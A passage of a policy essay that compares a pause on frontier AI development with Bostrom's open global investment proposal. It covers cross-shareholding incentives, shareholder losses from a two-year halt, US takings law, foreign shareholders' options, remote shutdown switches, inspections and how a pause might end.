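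Wide shareholding might make companies and countries less eager to race, because an investor who owns part of both competitors gains less when one beats the other. The prisoner's dilemma between laboratories A and B shows how large these shareholdings would have to be. Each laboratory gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Suppose that A's owners also own a fraction *k* of B. If B stops, they get 3 + 3*k* when A stops and 4 when A races. If B races, they get 4*k* when A stops and 1 + *k* when A races. Stopping is better in both cases if

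*k* > 1/3

An index fund with the same stake in every company would always want both companies to stop, since *k* is 1. Cross-ownership on that scale would remove the dilemma without inspectors or penalties.

Actual stakes are smaller. Google owns its own laboratory outright and 13.4% of Anthropic, so its *k* is about 0.13 if the two laboratories are equally valuable. Bostrom suggests that a foreign country might own up to 20% of AGI Corp, so a Chinese government with its own project would have a *k* of at most 0.2. Its true stake would be lower still, because shares mainly bring money and the payoffs also include influence and safety. Index funds have the right incentives but lack the votes to act on them, at least at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote everyone else. A fund that told competing companies to stop might also face antitrust action.

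Shareholders also have a reason to oppose a pause, because investors dislike waiting far more than most people do. Investors might treat profits that arrive a year late as worth about 10% less. Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of going well and that shareholders get nothing if it goes badly. A two-year pause pays for itself in expected future profits only if the chance of a good outcome rises to

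0.80 × 1.1<sup>2</sup> = 96.8%

If 0.8% of people alive today die each year, a two-year pause only has to raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 81.3% (0.80/0.992<sup>2</sup>) to leave them as likely to live to benefit. A pause that raised the chance to 90% would therefore be good for a pensioner personally, but bad for the pensioner's shares.

Bostrom expects shareholders in an AGI company to look beyond profit, because its products could change their lives so much in other ways. This is plausible for a parent who owns a few shares, but less so for a fund manager whose job is to earn returns. Fund managers hold many of the votes. Bostrom cites a 2017 study finding that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms.

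Some measures that protect investors from expropriation would also work against a pause. Bostrom suggests that AGI companies invest in lobbying so they can resist calls for nationalisation. He notes that American defence contractors have protected themselves by hiring former officials and placing factories in the districts of important politicians. He also notes that an AGI company might resist a shutdown by warning of Chinese competition. None of this requires a majority of the votes. Wide ownership would therefore probably hinder a long halt more than help it, unless cross-holdings became much larger and founders gave up some control.

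### A two-year halt

Suppose AGI Corp is worth $1.4 trillion, roughly what Anthropic's share price implied in November 2026, and foreigners own 40% of it. The American government orders the company to stop training more capable models for two years but lets it keep selling its existing ones. Assume that existing models account for 30% of the company's value and future models for 70%, or $980 billion, and that investors again discount delayed profits by 10% a year.

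| What happens | Loss to all shareholders | Loss to foreign shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer stops for two years, then resumes | $170 billion | $68 billion |
| Foreign competitors continue and take half of the company's future profits | $575 billion | $230 billion |
| The halt never ends | $980 billion | $392 billion |

If a halt is coming anyway, shareholders should care more about whether their companies' competitors also stop than about a few extra months. Investors who lobbied hard against a halt in one country might therefore support one that covered China too. This is one of the more promising ways wide ownership could help.

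In Bostrom's terms, the pause order is regulation, because the host government keeps the power to stop development on safety grounds and shareholders still own everything they owned before.

American courts would probably agree. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners demanded compensation after a planning agency stopped them from building near Lake Tahoe for 32 months, eight months longer than the halt imagined here. The Supreme Court held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking of property. It said courts should weigh the circumstances, including how much the owners lose, what they could reasonably have expected when they invested, and what kind of action the government took. It also suggested that a ban of more than a year might deserve special scepticism.

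Investors in Anthropic would have trouble arguing that a safety halt was unexpected. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, which could make regulatory intervention more likely. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the risk section ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing.

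The answer could change if the government behaved differently during the halt. If it let a military laboratory keep working on the company's models, foreign shareholders could fairly say that it had taken the company's most valuable asset for itself. They could say the same if it let a favoured American competitor continue, set standards that nobody could meet, or offered to buy the company after the halt had lowered its price. A government that meant only to improve safety should be willing to rule out all four in advance.

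Shareholders would bear the loss unless the government chose to compensate them. Compensation would reassure investors, but a government facing a bill of $170 billion for each company might hesitate to stop a dangerous project. It would be better for the government to announce, before the shares go on sale, that it will not pay for safety halts. Investors who expected a 50% chance of a coordinated two-year halt would then pay about 6% less for the shares, so the people bearing the loss would have accepted the risk in return for a lower price.

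The government might still have to pay for physical property. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain to move chips into monitored buildings, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment. An owner could receive money for a few racks of chips while AGI Corp's shareholders received nothing for $170 billion in lost value, because the law often treats seizing an object differently from restricting its use.

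### What foreign shareholders could do

Bostrom lists six ways in which other governments could influence an AGI company, but most would do little against a halt ordered by its host government. Their shareholder votes would not help, because a board can't vote to disobey the law. They could restrict the company's products in their own markets, but this would damage their own investment. If the company were a public benefit corporation, they could sue it for neglecting its public purpose, but it would reply that it was obeying a safety order. They could complain through diplomatic channels or use whatever remedies earlier agreements gave them. A treaty that protected investors but also allowed safety rules would leave them arguing about the host government's motives.

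The sixth option is more dangerous because it could give a foreign government a way to break the pause. To protect investors from expropriation, Bostrom would place some of the company's data centres and perhaps its model weights abroad, where foreign governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises. But a government that seized a data centre with the weights inside could use it to continue the forbidden training. If governments want both a pause and this protection for investors, they need the same limits on training everywhere the company has chips.

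Bostrom's remote switches would not end the halt either, because they can only turn data centres off, but they could help enforce one. If the United States announced a halt and then secretly resumed training for its army, enough foreign governments acting together could shut down the data centres involved. Scher and colleagues mention a similar device for their treaty that would let American and Chinese officials each permanently disable the other country's large chip clusters, although their draft does not require it. The switches in the two proposals serve different purposes, but making them resistant to tampering would be much the same engineering problem.

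Inspections could also support both a pause and shared ownership. Foreign shareholders would need to know whether the American government had really stopped frontier AI development or had quietly taken it over. Inspectors who checked that nobody was training a frontier model could tell both China and foreign investors, such as a Norwegian pension fund. Inspections could therefore make investors' property more secure, even though the pause made it less profitable.

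### Whether the order matters

The two approaches conflict most at the end of a long halt. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored AI project among their suggested conditions for lifting restrictions, but they do not say who would own it, what would happen to existing companies, or who would receive the profits. Somebody would have to answer those questions before the project could begin.

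If OGI came first, it would make a pause harder to end in the way its designers intended, by merging the companies into a single project. Governments would have spent years promising shareholders that nobody would take their companies away. To merge the companies, governments would have to get the shareholders' consent, break that promise, or buy them out, which could cost more than $1 trillion for one company. The project could offer shares in itself instead of cash, but governments and investors would then have to agree on what each company was worth after a long halt.

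Starting with a pause would give governments time to settle ownership before anyone had AGI, when sharing control of it might be easier. MIRI warns that a halt carries a greater risk of permanent authoritarian rule if it comes after one party, such as an American national project, has gained a decisive advantage. The same concern applies to OGI-1, since a halt after one company had pulled far ahead would leave the host government with enormous influence over everyone else.

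Bostrom acknowledges that China might be more willing to close its own projects for a joint intergovernmental project than for an American company, even one whose shares it could buy on equal terms. He thinks a joint project that included both countries is unlikely at present. He suggests that even rival powers might consider slowing down on their own and relying on the shared company if the danger became overwhelmingly clear. But a government frightened enough to give up its own project would also have good reason to demand that the American company stop.

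The separation argument therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and how it ends. Governments could impose a six-month pause with a fixed end date without changing anyone's shares or votes, and OGI could continue afterwards. A halt that ends only when the world trusts a single project would replace OGI's answer to the ownership question, even if nobody intended that.

| | Pause | Open global investment |
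|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Gain time before AI becomes more capable | Spread control of AGI companies and the profits from them |
| Main actors | Frontier developers, governments and inspectors | Companies, shareholders and the host government |
| Duration | Until a set date or until the parties meet stated conditions | Mainly the period before superintelligence |
| Enforcement | Inspections, penalties, export controls and the threat that others will resume | Company law, property rights, host-government regulation and the cost of seizing a company |
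| Risks addressed most directly | Loss of control and misuse of more capable models | Seizure by one government, exclusion of other countries and some of the rivalry between them |
| Left undecided | Who owns the companies, and often who may build AGI afterwards | Whether AGI is safe enough to build, and when development should stop |
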